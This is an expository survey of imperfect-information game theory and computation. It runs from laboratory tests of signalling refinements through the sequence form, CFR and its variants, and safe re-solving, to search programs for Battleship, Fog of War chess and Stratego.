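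One reply is to include the doubt in the game tree, as the 1982 models of the chain store did with a small chance that the chain prefers to fight. A price war then has a positive probability, so players can use Bayes' rule to work out what to believe after it, but the answer depends on which unusual types the modeller includes. Hillas and Kohlberg also point out that equilibrium theorists take an established way of playing as given and check whether it would give a rational player a reason to depart from it, rather than trying to deduce behaviour from rationality alone.

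### What people do in the laboratory

Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990), in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, tested these ideas on students at three universities and technical staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In each of 13 sessions, six people played several signalling games, usually for ten rounds each. A computer network paired them anonymously and at random in every round. Senders had two equally likely types and chose from three messages, and receivers chose from three replies. Each point was worth 25 cents.

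Six of the games had two equilibria, one of which passed a stricter test than the other did. The table shows how often each equilibrium occurred in rounds six to ten. The later tests restrict beliefs even more than divinity does.

| Stricter test | Equilibrium that passes | Equilibrium that fails | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential equilibrium | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Intuitive criterion | 68% | 3% | 29% |
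| Divinity | 43% | 10% | 47% |
| Universal divinity | 37% | 32% | 31% |
| Never a weak best response | 20% | 43% | 37% |
| Stability | 56% | 6% | 38% |

The intuitive criterion seems to predict well in its own game, and in a twenty-round session, every outcome in the last ten rounds agreed with it. But in the divinity game, the two equilibria together account for only 53% of outcomes, even though both satisfy the intuitive criterion, because each test in the table includes all the earlier ones. The stable equilibrium is also the stricter one in all six games. People reached it about two-thirds of the time in the first two games but only a third of the time in the next three. Banks and colleagues conclude that no refinement predicts well in every game.

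Most of the failures came from senders. In both equilibria of the intuitive-criterion game, the two types of sender send the same message, but 90% of one type and only 50% of the other sent the intuitive message. The second type would have earned more in the other equilibrium. Receivers rarely chose a reply when another was better regardless of what they believed.

Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt also found that the two types behaved differently in a test of the beer-quiche game. They suspected that people learn what a message means from early rounds instead of reasoning about who could gain from sending it. In the original game, strong beginners would tend to order beer and weak ones quiche. Receivers would learn to leave beer drinkers alone, weak senders would switch to beer, and the group would reach the intuitive equilibrium without using the intuitive argument. With other payoffs, early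 habits could teach receivers the opposite. According to *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games* (2000), Brandts and Holt confirmed in experiments that such learning can lead to a less refined equilibrium. Their account predicts which way players switch but not how fast they do it.

Experiments closer to real economic settings have also contradicted the refinements. In *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets*, firms had more information than investors and could burn money as a signal. The reasoning behind the intuitive criterion often predicted badly when another sequential equilibrium was better for everyone. *Forward induction and the excess capacity puzzle* (Brandts, Cabrales and Charness, 2003) tested a game in which firms compete for a market and can recover only part of what they spend on capacity. The incumbent tended to keep the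 market, contrary to the forward induction argument.

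## How is an equilibrium of such a game computed?

The signalling games in these experiments have only a few moves, so one can find their equilibria by hand. Larger games need an algorithm. In a game of perfect information, backward induction visits each history once, so a tree twice as large takes about twice as long. If moves are hidden, one could list every pure strategy of both players in a table and solve the table with the linear program for one-shot games. But a player with 20 information sets and two moves at each has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 pure strategies, and each additional information set doubles that number.

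Reduced strategies leave out redundant instructions, but they too become too numerous as the game grows. The table below counts player 1's options in three versions of small Battleship with one-cell ships. A sequence is a list of the player's own moves on the way to some point in the tree, including the empty list at the start.

| Board and shots per player | Reduced strategies | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
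| Three cells, two shots | 36 | 49 |
| Two by two, three shots | 27,648 | 741 |
| Three by two, three shots | about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 15,343 |

The numbers of possible instructions multiply because a strategy needs one for everything the opponent might do, whereas the numbers of sequences only add up because each sequence follows a single path. With perfect recall, a player has one sequence ending in each move at each information set, plus the empty sequence. The player with 20 information sets and two moves at each therefore has 20 × 2 + 1 = 41 sequences.

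### Weights for sequences

*Efficient Computation of Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games* (Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel, 1996) describes the sequence form, a method that computes equilibria using sequences instead of complete plans. Several people found the central idea independently, starting with Romanovskii in 1962.

Each sequence s gets a weight w(s), which is the product of the probabilities of the player's moves in it. This is the chance that the player makes all those moves, provided that the opponent and chance give them the opportunity. The weights must satisfy

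w(empty sequence) = 1,

w(s) ≥ 0 for every sequence s,

sum of w(sa) over all moves a at I = w(s), for every information set I of the player,

where s is the sequence that leads to I, and sa is s followed by a. Perfect recall guarantees that only one sequence leads to each information set.

Suppose player 1 in the three-cell game hides on the left with probability 3/4, and after hiding there fires left with probability 2/3 and at the centre with probability 1/3. The sequence "hide left" has weight 3/4, "hide left, fire left" has weight 1/2, and "hide left, fire at the centre" has weight 1/4. The last two weights add up to the first, as the condition requires. Dividing a sequence's weight by the weight of the sequence one move shorter gives the probability of the last move.

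The probabilities of a behaviour strategy would be a more obvious choice of variables. But if a player moves three times before an ending, the chance of reaching it contains three of those probabilities multiplied together, and a linear program can't multiply its variables. The weight of the sequence replaces that product with a single number. For an ending z, let c(z) be the product of the chance probabilities on the way there, w₁(z) and w₂(z) the weights of the two players' sequences, and u(z) the payoff to player 1. Player 1's average payoff is then

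sum of c(z) × w₁(z) × w₂(z) × u(z) over all endings z.

The payoff matrix therefore needs entries only for the endings of the tree, as Chakrabarti, Diakonikolas and Kroer (2023) explain in *Block-Coordinate Methods and Restarting for Solving Extensive-Form Games*. In the three-cell game, the matrix needs 135 entries, while a table of reduced strategies has 36 × 108 = 3,888.

### A linear program about the size of the tree

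The formula still multiplies player 1's weights by player 2's. To remove player 2's weights, the program uses the fact that a player facing a fixed opponent can work backwards over information sets. For each information set J of player 2, it has a variable q(J), which represents what player 1 can expect from there on if player 2 replies as well as possible, multiplied by the chance that player 1's moves and the chance moves allow play to get there. For every move a at J, the program requires

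q(J) ≤ payoffs at endings that follow a directly + sum of q(J′) over player 2's possible next information sets J′.

"Directly" means that player 2 doesn't move again. Each payoff is multiplied by its weight c(z) × w₁(z). The condition must hold for every move a, so q(J) can be no higher than what player 2's best move leaves player 1. Solving the program gives the weights for player 1 that make the total at the start of the game as large as possible.

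In Myerson's card game, player 1 sees a red or black card and folds or raises, and player 2 passes or meets the raise without seeing the card. Let x be the probability of raising with red and y the probability of raising with black. The program is

maximise q + (1 − x)/2 − (1 − y)/2,

subject to q ≤ x/2 + y/2 (player 2 passes) and q ≤ x − y (player 2 meets the raise),

with x and y between 0 and 1. The best x is 1. The two limits on q are then 1/2 + y/2 and 1 − y, which are equal at y = 1/3, the bluffing frequency in the equilibrium. This gives q = 2/3 and a value of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 for player 1. A program of the same kind for player 2 finds how often to meet the raise.

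For the zero-sum version of the three-cell game, in which a player loses only 1 point for losing a ship, the program would have 74 variables, 23 equations and 57 inequalities, not counting the requirement that weights not be negative. In general, the program grows in proportion to the tree, so an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall can be found in polynomial time. In November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which means that the number of arithmetic operations doesn't grow with the number of digits in the data (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*).

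*Computing Normal Form Perfect Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games* (von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman, 2002) reports experiments in which the sequence form worked for larger games but reduced strategies did not. By 2007, according to Miltersen and Sørensen, researchers had used the linear program on versions of poker with millions of information sets.

The solution guarantees the value of the game, but it can fail to exploit an opponent's mistakes. When Miltersen and Sørensen solved their Christmas game with Gambit, a software package for game theory, its solution had Alice always guess heads after Bob's gift. They address this by solving further linear programs. After finding the value, their procedure identifies the opponent's mistakes and chooses an optimal strategy that maximizes the opponent's smallest loss from any of them. It repeats this for any mistakes that remain.

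Suppose Alice guesses heads with probability g after a gift. If Bob gives the gift, he loses an average of 1 + g pennies when the hidden penny is heads up and 2 − g when it is tails up. Without the gift, he loses half a penny on average. The smaller of the two losses from giving is largest at g = 1/2, so Alice should guess heads or tails with equal probability. Miltersen and Sørensen prove that the whole procedure takes polynomial time and finds a proper equilibrium.

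### Where computation becomes hard

The sequence form doesn't work without perfect recall, because several sequences may lead to the same information set. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved in 1992 that finding a strategy with the best guarantee is NP-hard in such games, even if they are zero-sum. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and finding one would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check.

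In *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen show that forgetting can make a game hard to solve even with one player and no chance moves. They start from a logical formula with clauses such as "x or y or not z". The player picks a clause by making pairs of left or right turns, and gets nothing if the two turns in a pair are the same. All the turns are in a single information set, so "left, right" and "right, left" are equally likely and the player can't favour any clause. The player then makes each variable in the clause true or false without remembering which clause it is, and gets 1 if the clause comes out true. With m clauses, the player can average 1/m only if some assignment makes every clause true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard NP-hard problem.

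A forgetful player's best strategy may require irrational probabilities. Suppose a driver passes three identical junctions, loses 2 for turning left at all of them, loses 1 for turning right at all of them, and otherwise loses nothing. If p is the probability of turning left at each junction, the average payoff is −2p³ − (1 − p)³, which is highest at p = √2 − 1, or about 0.414.

Restricting players to pure strategies can also make the problem harder, although there are fewer strategies to choose from. In zero-sum games with perfect recall and chance moves, finding the pure strategy with the best guarantee is NP-hard, while the linear program finds the best random strategy in polynomial time. Without chance moves, however, a version of backward induction finds the best pure strategy in time proportional to the size of the tree. An opponent who knows your pure strategy can then predict every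 move you will make, so hiding your moves gains you nothing. One can therefore treat the opponent as someone who sees everything and value each of your own information sets I as

V(I) = max over moves a of (min over histories h in I of V(ha)).

In the two-harbour game, this gives the shooter 0, since either shot misses in one of the harbours.

Games that are not zero-sum are hard in another way. Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but finding one in a game with two or more players is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. A typical problem in this class is to find an end of a path in an enormous network of one-way paths, given a point where one path begins. That path must end somewhere, but following it may take exponentially many steps, and no known method always finds an end in polynomial time. Since any payoff table can be turned into an extensive game, finding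 an equilibrium of an extensive game is at least as hard.

Accepting an approximate equilibrium makes the computation easier only up to a point. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the best polynomial-time algorithm for two players finds strategies from which neither can gain more than about 0.31 by switching. For three players, the bound is 1/2. As the number of players grows, the known bounds approach 1, which any strategies satisfy. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this may be unavoidable. If no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee some fixed bound below 1 for some fixed number of players, then for every fixed bound below 1 there is a number of players for which none can guarantee it.

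### Learning from regret

An algorithm can play the game against itself many times and adjust both players' strategies, instead of solving one large linear program. Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in 2007. *GPU-CFR* (Li and Huang, 2026) calls it the standard solver for extensive games with imperfect information.

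The regret for a move is the amount by which it would have done better than the player's current strategy. CFR adds up each move's regret over all rounds. In the next round, it chooses each move with probability proportional to its total regret, and ignores moves whose total is negative. If no total is positive, it gives every move the same probability.

In the two-harbour game, for example, a hit scores 1 in A and 2 in B, and both players start by choosing each harbour half the time.

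| | Shooter, A | Shooter, B | Hider, A | Hider, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in round 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average payoff in round 1 | 1/2 | 1 | −1/2 | −1 |
| Total regret after round 1 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| Probability in round 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average payoff in round 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Total regret after round 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −9/4 |
| Probability in round 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |

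In round 1 the shooter averages 3/4. Firing only at A would have scored 1/4 less, and firing only at B 1/4 more. In round 2 the shooter therefore always fires at B, and by the same reasoning the hider always hides at A. The shooter misses, but a shot at A would have scored 1, so the total regret for A rises from −1/4 to 3/4, while the total for B stays at 1/4. In round 3 the shooter therefore fires at A with probability 3/4.

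In a larger tree, CFR does the same at every information set separately. Let r(h) again be the product of the probabilities of all chance and opponent moves leading to history h, and let U(ha) be the player's average payoff if play continues from h with move a and then follows the current strategies. With b(a | I) as the current probability of move a at information set I, the formulas are

v(I, a) = sum of r(h) × U(ha) over all histories h in I,

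v(I) = sum of b(a | I) × v(I, a) over all moves a at I,

R(I, a) = sum of v(I, a) − v(I) over all rounds so far,

new b(a | I) = R⁺(I, a) / sum of R⁺(I, a′) over all moves a′ at I,

where R⁺ is R if R is positive and 0 otherwise. The value v is "counterfactual" because it leaves out the probabilities of the player's own earlier moves, as if the player had been trying to reach I. CFR doesn't convert r(h) into a belief by dividing it by its sum over the information set, so a mistake at an information set counts in proportion to how often the opponent and chance let play get there.

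Suppose both players in the card game start by making every choice with probability 1/2. Player 2's information set after a raise contains a red history and a black one, each with r(h) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Passing is worth −1 × 1/4 − 1 × 1/4 = −1/2, and meeting the raise is worth −2 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/4 = 0. The current strategy is worth −1/4, so the regrets are −1/4 for passing and 1/4 for meeting the raise. Player 2 therefore meets every raise in round 2. Player 1 bluffs every time in round 2, because raising with black lost less on average than folding in round 1.

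### Why the average converges

The average of each player's strategies over all rounds approaches equilibrium, but the strategies in individual rounds need not converge. In round 9 of the two-harbour game, for example, the shooter always fires at A and the hider always chooses B. In round 17, they do the opposite.

To see why, let R₁ be the shooter's largest total regret after T rounds and R₂ the hider's. R₁/T is the difference between the shooter's best possible score against the hider's average strategy and the shooter's actual average score. R₂/T is the difference between the actual average score and the lowest score to which the hider could have held the shooter's average strategy. When we add the two, the actual score cancels out, which leaves

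(R₁ + R₂)/T = best score against the average hider − lowest score for the average shooter.

The value of the game lies between the two scores on the right, so their difference is the sum of the two average strategies' exploitabilities. If it is close to zero, both strategies are close to optimal. After two rounds, the average hider chooses A with probability 3/4, so the shooter could score 3/4 by firing at A. The average shooter fires at A with probability 1/4, so the hider could hold the score to 1/4 by choosing A. The difference is 1/2, which equals (3/4 + 1/4)/2. It falls to about 0.34 after nine rounds and 0.30 after 17.

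It keeps falling because total regrets grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The player chooses moves in proportion to their positive total regrets, so multiplying each positive total by that move's new regret and adding the results always gives zero. The sum of the squares of the positive totals can therefore grow in one round by at most the sum of the squares of the new regrets, which is at most 4 in the two-harbour game. After T rounds, the sum of the squares of the positive totals is at most 4T, so no total regret exceeds 2√T, and the difference between the two scores is at most 4/√T. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.01 would take 160,000 rounds, and halving that difference would take four times as many.

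Zinkevich and colleagues extended this argument to trees by proving that a player's regret for the whole game is no larger than the sum of the positive regrets at the player's information sets. Reducing regret at each set separately is therefore enough. The average has to be an average of sequence weights, because the payoff is linear in those. At an information set I, this means

average b(a | I) = sum of w(I) × b(a | I) over all rounds / sum of w(I) over all rounds,

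where w(I) is the weight of the player's own moves leading to I in that round. A round in which the player would never have gone to I doesn't affect the average there.

The proof requires a two-player zero-sum game, because otherwise the actual scores don't cancel. In the three-cell game, where losing a ship lowers a player's score by more than sinking one raises it, both players' average regrets could approach zero without their average strategies approaching a Nash equilibrium.

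### Faster versions and larger games

CFR stores only two running totals for each move at each information set, one for its regret and one for the average strategy. In *StratFormer* (2026), a million rounds on a test game with 936 information sets brought exploitability below 10⁻⁶. If the error had shrunk only as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, it would have fallen by a factor of 1,000.

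In 2014, Oskari Tammelin introduced CFR+, a small change that makes the method much faster in practice. It resets negative total regrets to zero after every round and gives later rounds more weight in the average. In the two-harbour game, the hider's regret for B falls to −9/4 after round 2, and under plain CFR the hider does not choose B again until round 7. With the reset, the hider chooses B again in round 4.

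CFR+ produced the best-known solution of a full-size game with hidden cards. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used it to essentially solve two-player limit hold'em, the version of Texas hold'em in which the rules fix the size of each bet. Their strategy was so close to an exact equilibrium that a lifetime of play would not be enough to tell the difference. The computation ran on many processors, on the scale of a supercomputer.

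Some other methods adjust the sequence weights directly, a little at a time, in the direction that improves the payoff. They have better theoretical guarantees, since their error can shrink in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T. In practice, though, CFR+ and related algorithms were the fastest in almost every game until Chakrabarti and colleagues beat CFR+ in some games by restarting a sequence-weight algorithm. Whenever the error has fallen to a fixed fraction of its size at the last restart, the algorithm starts again from its current solution and discards the earlier, worse rounds. Restarting also sometimes made CFR+ much faster.

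Language models have since helped find new versions of CFR. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions with the best scores. They started from CFR+ and scored each version by its exploitability after 1,000 rounds of four small games. They then tested the best version on these and 14 other games, including small versions of Battleship. They counted 10,198 information states in Battleship on a two-by-two board and 160,491 on a three-by-two board.

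The winning version had the lowest exploitability in 15 of the 18 games and was among the best three in all of them. Its performance came mostly from three features. It leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average, discards negative regrets almost immediately, and uses predictions of the next round's regrets as well as past ones. A simpler version with only these features typically had about six times the exploitability of the full version in the four training games, but about a quarter less in the other 14, because the rest of the program was mostly fitted to the training games. Several of the test games have three or four players, where CFR's guarantee doesn't hold, so the scores in those games measure how well the algorithms do without it.

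Li and Huang made CFR faster without changing its formulas. Graphics processors are good at doing many similar calculations at once, but a CFR round consists of millions of small steps that depend on each other. Earlier versions for graphics processors were slower than good programs for ordinary processors. Because the tree and its information sets stay the same from round to round and only the numbers change, GPU-CFR works out the order of the steps once, groups those at the same depth of the tree, and replays the same list in every round.

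On eight games, the new program was 30 to 80 times as fast as the fastest earlier version on the same graphics processor. On the four largest games, it was 14 to 258 times as fast as LiteEFG, one of the fastest open-source programs for ordinary processors. A part of no-limit hold'em with 83,040 information sets, counted for both players and including endings, takes 0.397 milliseconds per round, so 10,000 rounds take about four seconds. Much of the gain comes from the reorganisation, since the new program running on eight threads of an ordinary processor was still 2 to 51 times as fast as the earlier one on the graphics processor.

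## Why can a program not search these games as it searches chess and Go?

CFR computes a strategy for every information set before play begins, which is impractical for the largest games. Chess is also too large for this, but a chess program doesn't need a complete strategy. On its turn it searches several moves ahead from the current position, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and works backwards from those estimates to choose a move. Alan Turing and David Champernowne wrote a program of this kind in 1948. The method suits chess because every position starts a subgame, so the program can ignore the rest of the tree.

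A player in a game with hidden moves has no single position to search from. The player's best choice also depends on what they would have done in situations that did not arise. If a poker player bets with a strong hand, the opponent's best reply depends on how often that player would have bet with a weak one. A program that considers only the cards it holds can't work out the opponent's best reply.

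### Four possible boards

*Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Burch and Lisý, 2023) illustrates the problem with a Battleship endgame on five-by-five boards. Each player has one undamaged ship left, and earlier shots have narrowed its position to two possibilities. Player 1's two-cell ship covers either A1 and A2 or A2 and B2. Player 2's three-cell ship covers either A1, A2 and A3 or A3, B3 and C3. Player 1 fires next, and whoever sinks the other's ship first wins.

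Suppose player 1's ship is on A1 and A2. Player 1 considers two histories possible, one for each position of player 2's ship. In a search from these two histories alone, player 1's ship is always in the same place, so player 2 plays as if they could see it and sinks it in two shots, while player 1 needs three. Every shot seems to lose, so the search gives player 1 no reason to prefer one cell to another.

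In the real game player 2 has to guess too. A shot at A2 is sure to hit, but player 2 must then choose between A1 and B2. If player 2 guesses wrong, player 1 gets a third shot, which wins the game if player 1's own guess was right. If all the positions are equally likely, player 1 wins one time in four. To calculate this, the search must also include the two histories in which player 1's ship is on A2 and B2, even though player 1 knows they did not happen.

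The four histories form a public state, which is the set of all histories that fit what both players have openly observed. Searching the whole set takes more computation than searching two histories, but a program that doesn't search can play very badly. Kubíček, Burch and Lisý trained a neural network on this version of Battleship for three days, and in this endgame it fired at one of the five sensible cells less than 45% of the time.

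### Solving part of the game again

Many programs for games with hidden moves start from a blueprint, a rough strategy for the whole game that they compute in advance. When play reaches a certain public state, they solve the rest of the game in more detail and follow the new strategy. This is called re-solving.

The new calculation needs probabilities for the histories it starts from. The simplest way to get them is to assume that both players have followed the blueprint so far. Researchers call this unsafe re-solving, because the opponent may have played differently in ways the program cannot detect.

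In the two-harbour game, where a hit scores 1 in A and 2 in B, every firing strategy has the same expected score against the equilibrium hider. A program that re-solves an equilibrium blueprint could therefore replace the equilibrium strategy with "always fire at A", which scores nothing if the hider switches to B.

A slightly wrong belief causes similar trouble. In rock-paper-scissors, if the opponent's blueprint strategy plays paper a little too often, the best reply is to play scissors every time, and an opponent who notices can always win with rock. In August 2026, Kubíček and colleagues tested neural networks on these two games, starting from blueprints that were almost impossible to exploit. Further training against a fixed belief moved the strategies towards a best reply and made them exploitable, unless a penalty kept them close to the blueprint.

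### An opponent who can decline

Burch, Johanson and Bowling found a way to re-solve part of a game without assuming that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. They add a decision for the opponent at the start of that part. The opponent, who knows their own hidden information, can either continue or stop and take a fixed payoff. This payoff is what the opponent could have earned from there by playing as well as possible against the blueprint. Researchers call the enlarged problem a gadget game.

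Suppose the shooter's blueprint in the two-harbour game fires at each harbour half the time. A hider in A then loses 1/2 on average and a hider in B loses 1. In the gadget game, a hider in A can accept a loss of 1/2 or face the new strategy, and a hider in B can accept a loss of 1 or do the same. If the new strategy fires at A with probability q, the shooter's scores against the two hiders add up to

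min(1/2, q) + min(1, 2(1 − q)).

The sum can't exceed 3/2, and the blueprint already reaches that, so any solution must reach it too. This means neither hider can do better by entering than by taking the fixed payoff. The new strategy is therefore no more exploitable than the blueprint, whatever the hider did earlier.

Because of this guarantee, re-solving may fail to improve a bad blueprint. In this example, the first condition requires q to be at least 1/2 and the second requires it to be at most 1/2, so the only solution is the blueprint itself. The equilibrium strategy, q = 2/3, would raise the shooter's guaranteed average from 1/2 to 2/3. But it would also reduce the score against a hider in B from 1 to 2/3, so the gadget game rules it out. Kubíček and colleagues give an extreme case in their January 2026 paper on re-solving. If the blueprint for rock-paper-scissors always plays rock,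 the only solution of the gadget game is to keep playing rock.

Re-solving was central to the first strong programs for two-player no-limit hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet. DeepStack reached expert level in 2017, and Libratus, described in a 2018 paper, beat top professionals.

### Matching pennies with a forfeit

A gadget game can also have many solutions, some much better than others in the whole game. The January paper illustrates this with a version of matching pennies. Player 2 secretly chooses heads or tails. Player 1 then either guesses, getting 1 if right and 0 if wrong, or forfeits, getting −1. The game is zero-sum, and in equilibrium both players choose heads and tails with equal probability, which gives player 1 an average of 1/2.

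Suppose player 1's blueprint forfeits half the time and guesses heads the other half. Player 1 then averages 1/2 × (−1) + 1/2 × 1 = 0 if player 2 chose heads, and 1/2 × (−1) + 1/2 × 0 = −1/2 if player 2 chose tails. These two averages are the fixed payoffs in the gadget game. A strategy solves the gadget game if player 1 gets at least 0 after heads and at least −1/2 after tails. All four strategies in the table meet both conditions.

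| Forfeit, heads, tails | After heads | After tails | Guaranteed average | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 (blueprint) | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 3/4, 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The blueprint counts as a solution even though forfeiting is always worse than guessing, because player 2 loses nothing by taking the fixed payoffs, and player 1's strategy is then never used. Nash equilibrium has the same weakness off the equilibrium path, which is why game theorists turned to sequential equilibrium.

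Kubíček and colleagues apply that idea by requiring player 2 to enter with a small probability after both heads and tails, then letting the probability shrink to zero. Forfeiting now lowers player 1's expected payoff, so only strategies that never forfeit remain, and exploitability is at most 1/2. This refinement is weaker than sequential equilibrium and easier to compute, because it allows mistakes only in the decision to enter. The blueprint determines which mistakes are more likely. Unsafe re-solving relies entirely on the same information, but this method uses it only to choose among strategies that are already safe.

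An older method, the max-margin gadget game, looks for the strategy whose smallest improvement on the blueprint, across all situations, is as large as possible. If player 1 never forfeits and guesses heads with probability h, the improvement is h after heads and (1 − h) + 1/2 after tails. The two are equal at h = 3/4, the third strategy in the table. This strategy is better than the blueprint, but it favours heads only because the blueprint did worse after tails and left more room for improvement there. In this example, max-margin excludes the equilibrium strategy, which the ordinary gadget game allows, although researchers had long considered max-margin the better method.

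Kubíček and colleagues tested the refinement on small card and dice games, using blueprints of varying quality. The refinement reduced exploitability by more than 50% in some cases and did not increase it in any. Unsafe re-solving did well with poor blueprints but did worse as the blueprints improved. With the refinement, the ordinary gadget game performed about as well as unsafe re-solving and kept its guarantee.

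### Stopping the search early

A chess program can stop searching after several moves and estimate a single value for each position reached. When moves are hidden, the estimate depends on how both players will choose later. Suppose the hider in the two-harbour game searches only as far as placing the ship, and assumes that the shooter will then fire at each harbour half the time. The estimated loss is 1/2 in A and 1 in B, so the hider always chooses A, and a shooter who learns this can hit the ship every time by firing at A.

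One remedy, which Kubíček, Burch and Lisý build on, lets the opponent choose among several ways to continue from the point where the search stops. If the shooter can choose between "always fire at A" and "always fire at B" without seeing the ship, the hider has to allow for both. The search then finds the right strategy, which is to hide in A two-thirds of the time.

Stopping early doesn't reduce the number of histories the search starts from. Even in the five-by-five version of Battleship, more than 100 million ship configurations are possible after the first move. In their August 2026 paper, Kubíček and colleagues avoid listing them by using a neural network to generate plausible sequences of past moves. The program then trains its playing network further on games that continue from those sequences. A small temporary network makes the opponent's decision to enter or stop, so the program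 never has to build the gadget game explicitly.

They tested this on seven-by-seven and ten-by-ten Battleship boards, allowing 10 or 30 seconds for each decision. The opponents were blueprints from separate training runs, which used the same extra time to continue general training from the start of the game. The programs that trained on the current situation won more than 80% of their games. The unsafe version often did better than the gadget version, although it has no guarantee.

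Nobody can compute exploitability on boards of this size. Kubíček and colleagues measured it in smaller games and found that the extra training greatly improved weak blueprints. With the strongest blueprints in two of the three games, the gadget version seemed to make play slightly more exploitable. They suggest that the training was too short and the samples too noisy, since the guarantee holds only for an exact solution.

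### What both players know together

In the Battleship endgame, suppose player 1's ship is on A1 and A2 and player 2's is on A1, A2 and A3. Each player knows where their own ship is, so both can rule out the history in which both ships are in their other possible positions. But player 1 thinks player 2's ship might be on A3, B3 and C3, and if it were, player 2 would consider that history possible. Player 1 therefore has to include that history to predict what player 2 will do.

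To find all the histories that matter in this way, we start with the true one and add every history that either player can't tell apart from it. We then add every history that either player can't tell apart from one of those, and repeat until there are none left to add. The result is the common-knowledge set. Both players know the true history is in this set, both know that they both know it, and so on.

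In two-player hold'em, this set is small enough to list. One player can hold any of 1,326 hands and the other any of the remaining 1,225, which makes about 1.6 million combinations before any shared cards are dealt. Bets are public, so both players know which bets led to the current situation.

Fog of War chess is much harder. A player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and wins by capturing the enemy king. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2026) estimate that an information set often contains a million positions and can contain a billion. Common-knowledge sets can reach 10¹⁸, far too many to list during a game.

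Positions in the same set can look unrelated. Zhang and Sandholm give an example of two positions in which each player has made two moves. In the first, White has moved both knights and Black has moved two pawns. In the second, White has moved a knight and a pawn, and Black has moved a pawn and the queen. It takes at least nine steps of "I think that you think" to connect the two positions.

### How Obscuro plays Fog of War chess

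Zhang and Sandholm's program, Obscuro, never constructs the common-knowledge set. It keeps a list of all the positions that fit its own observations, usually no more than a million. On each turn, it selects at most a few hundred of them at random and combines them with the tree saved from the previous turn. A position stays in the tree only if, given what Obscuro has observed, the opponent might believe it is the true one. This rule would keep all four histories in the Battleship endgame but discard a chess position nine steps away.

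Obscuro then computes an approximate equilibrium of the current tree with a version of CFR+, extends the tree where the players' strategies are likely to lead, and repeats these two steps until its time runs out. It estimates the value of new positions with Stockfish 14, an ordinary chess program that evaluates them as if both players could see the whole board.

The method isn't always sound in theory, because the discarded positions could matter to the decision, but it works well in practice. In 1,000 games against the strongest earlier program, Obscuro won 834, drew 33 and lost 133, for a score of 85.1%. It won 97 of 100 completed games against people of varying strength. In August 2024 it beat the top-ranked player on chess.com 16 to 4 in 20 games over two days, although the player could study the first ten games overnight.

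To find out how much of this came from the search, Zhang and Sandholm replaced Stockfish with a simple formula that counts material and visible squares. The weakened program still scored 55% against the earlier one. They also tested the limit on Obscuro's randomness, which lets it choose among at most three moves, and randomize only if it calculates that doing so is safe. Obscuro scored 70.2% against a version without this limit. An approximate equilibrium can give some probability to poor moves, so more random play isn't necessarily better.

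### Why self-play needs damping

Stratego has even more hidden information, since each player can arrange their 40 pieces in more than 10³³ ways. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) concluded that existing search methods couldn't handle the game. Their program, DeepNash, learned by playing against itself and used no search. It won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website and reached third place there.

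Ordinary self-play can keep cycling through the same strategies, as the shooter and the hider did in the two-harbour game. DeepNash avoided this by penalising strategies that moved too far from a reference strategy.

Suppose each player in the two-harbour game loses η times the distance of their strategy from an even mix, measured by relative entropy, a standard way of comparing probabilities. If the hider picks A with probability p and the shooter fires at A with probability q, the best choices satisfy

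q / (1 − q) = exp((p − 2(1 − p)) / η),

p / (1 − p) = exp((2(1 − q) − q) / η).

With η = 1, the solution is q = 0.48 and p = 0.64. With η = 0.1, it is q = 0.64 and p = 0.69. As η approaches zero, both probabilities approach 2/3, the equilibrium of the original game. But a weak penalty does little to prevent overshooting, so the players must also change their strategies in smaller steps as η falls.

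DeepNash kept the strength of the penalty fixed and repeatedly replaced the reference strategy with the one it had just learned. A later program, Ataraxos, weakens the penalty and shrinks its steps together, so it can learn quickly at first and still improve later. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues describe it in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), which *Nature* published in 2026.

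### How Ataraxos searches

Ataraxos uses one neural network to arrange its pieces and another to choose moves, both trained through self-play. A third network can learn to predict the opponent's hidden pieces because their identities are known in self-play games.

During a game, Ataraxos samples boards consistent with its observations, with more likely boards appearing more often. It tries each candidate move on these boards, plays on for up to 40 moves using its own network for both sides, and averages the estimated results. It then treats these averages like training results, updates its strategy once more for the current decision, and draws a move from the updated strategy. This takes about 1.3 seconds per move.

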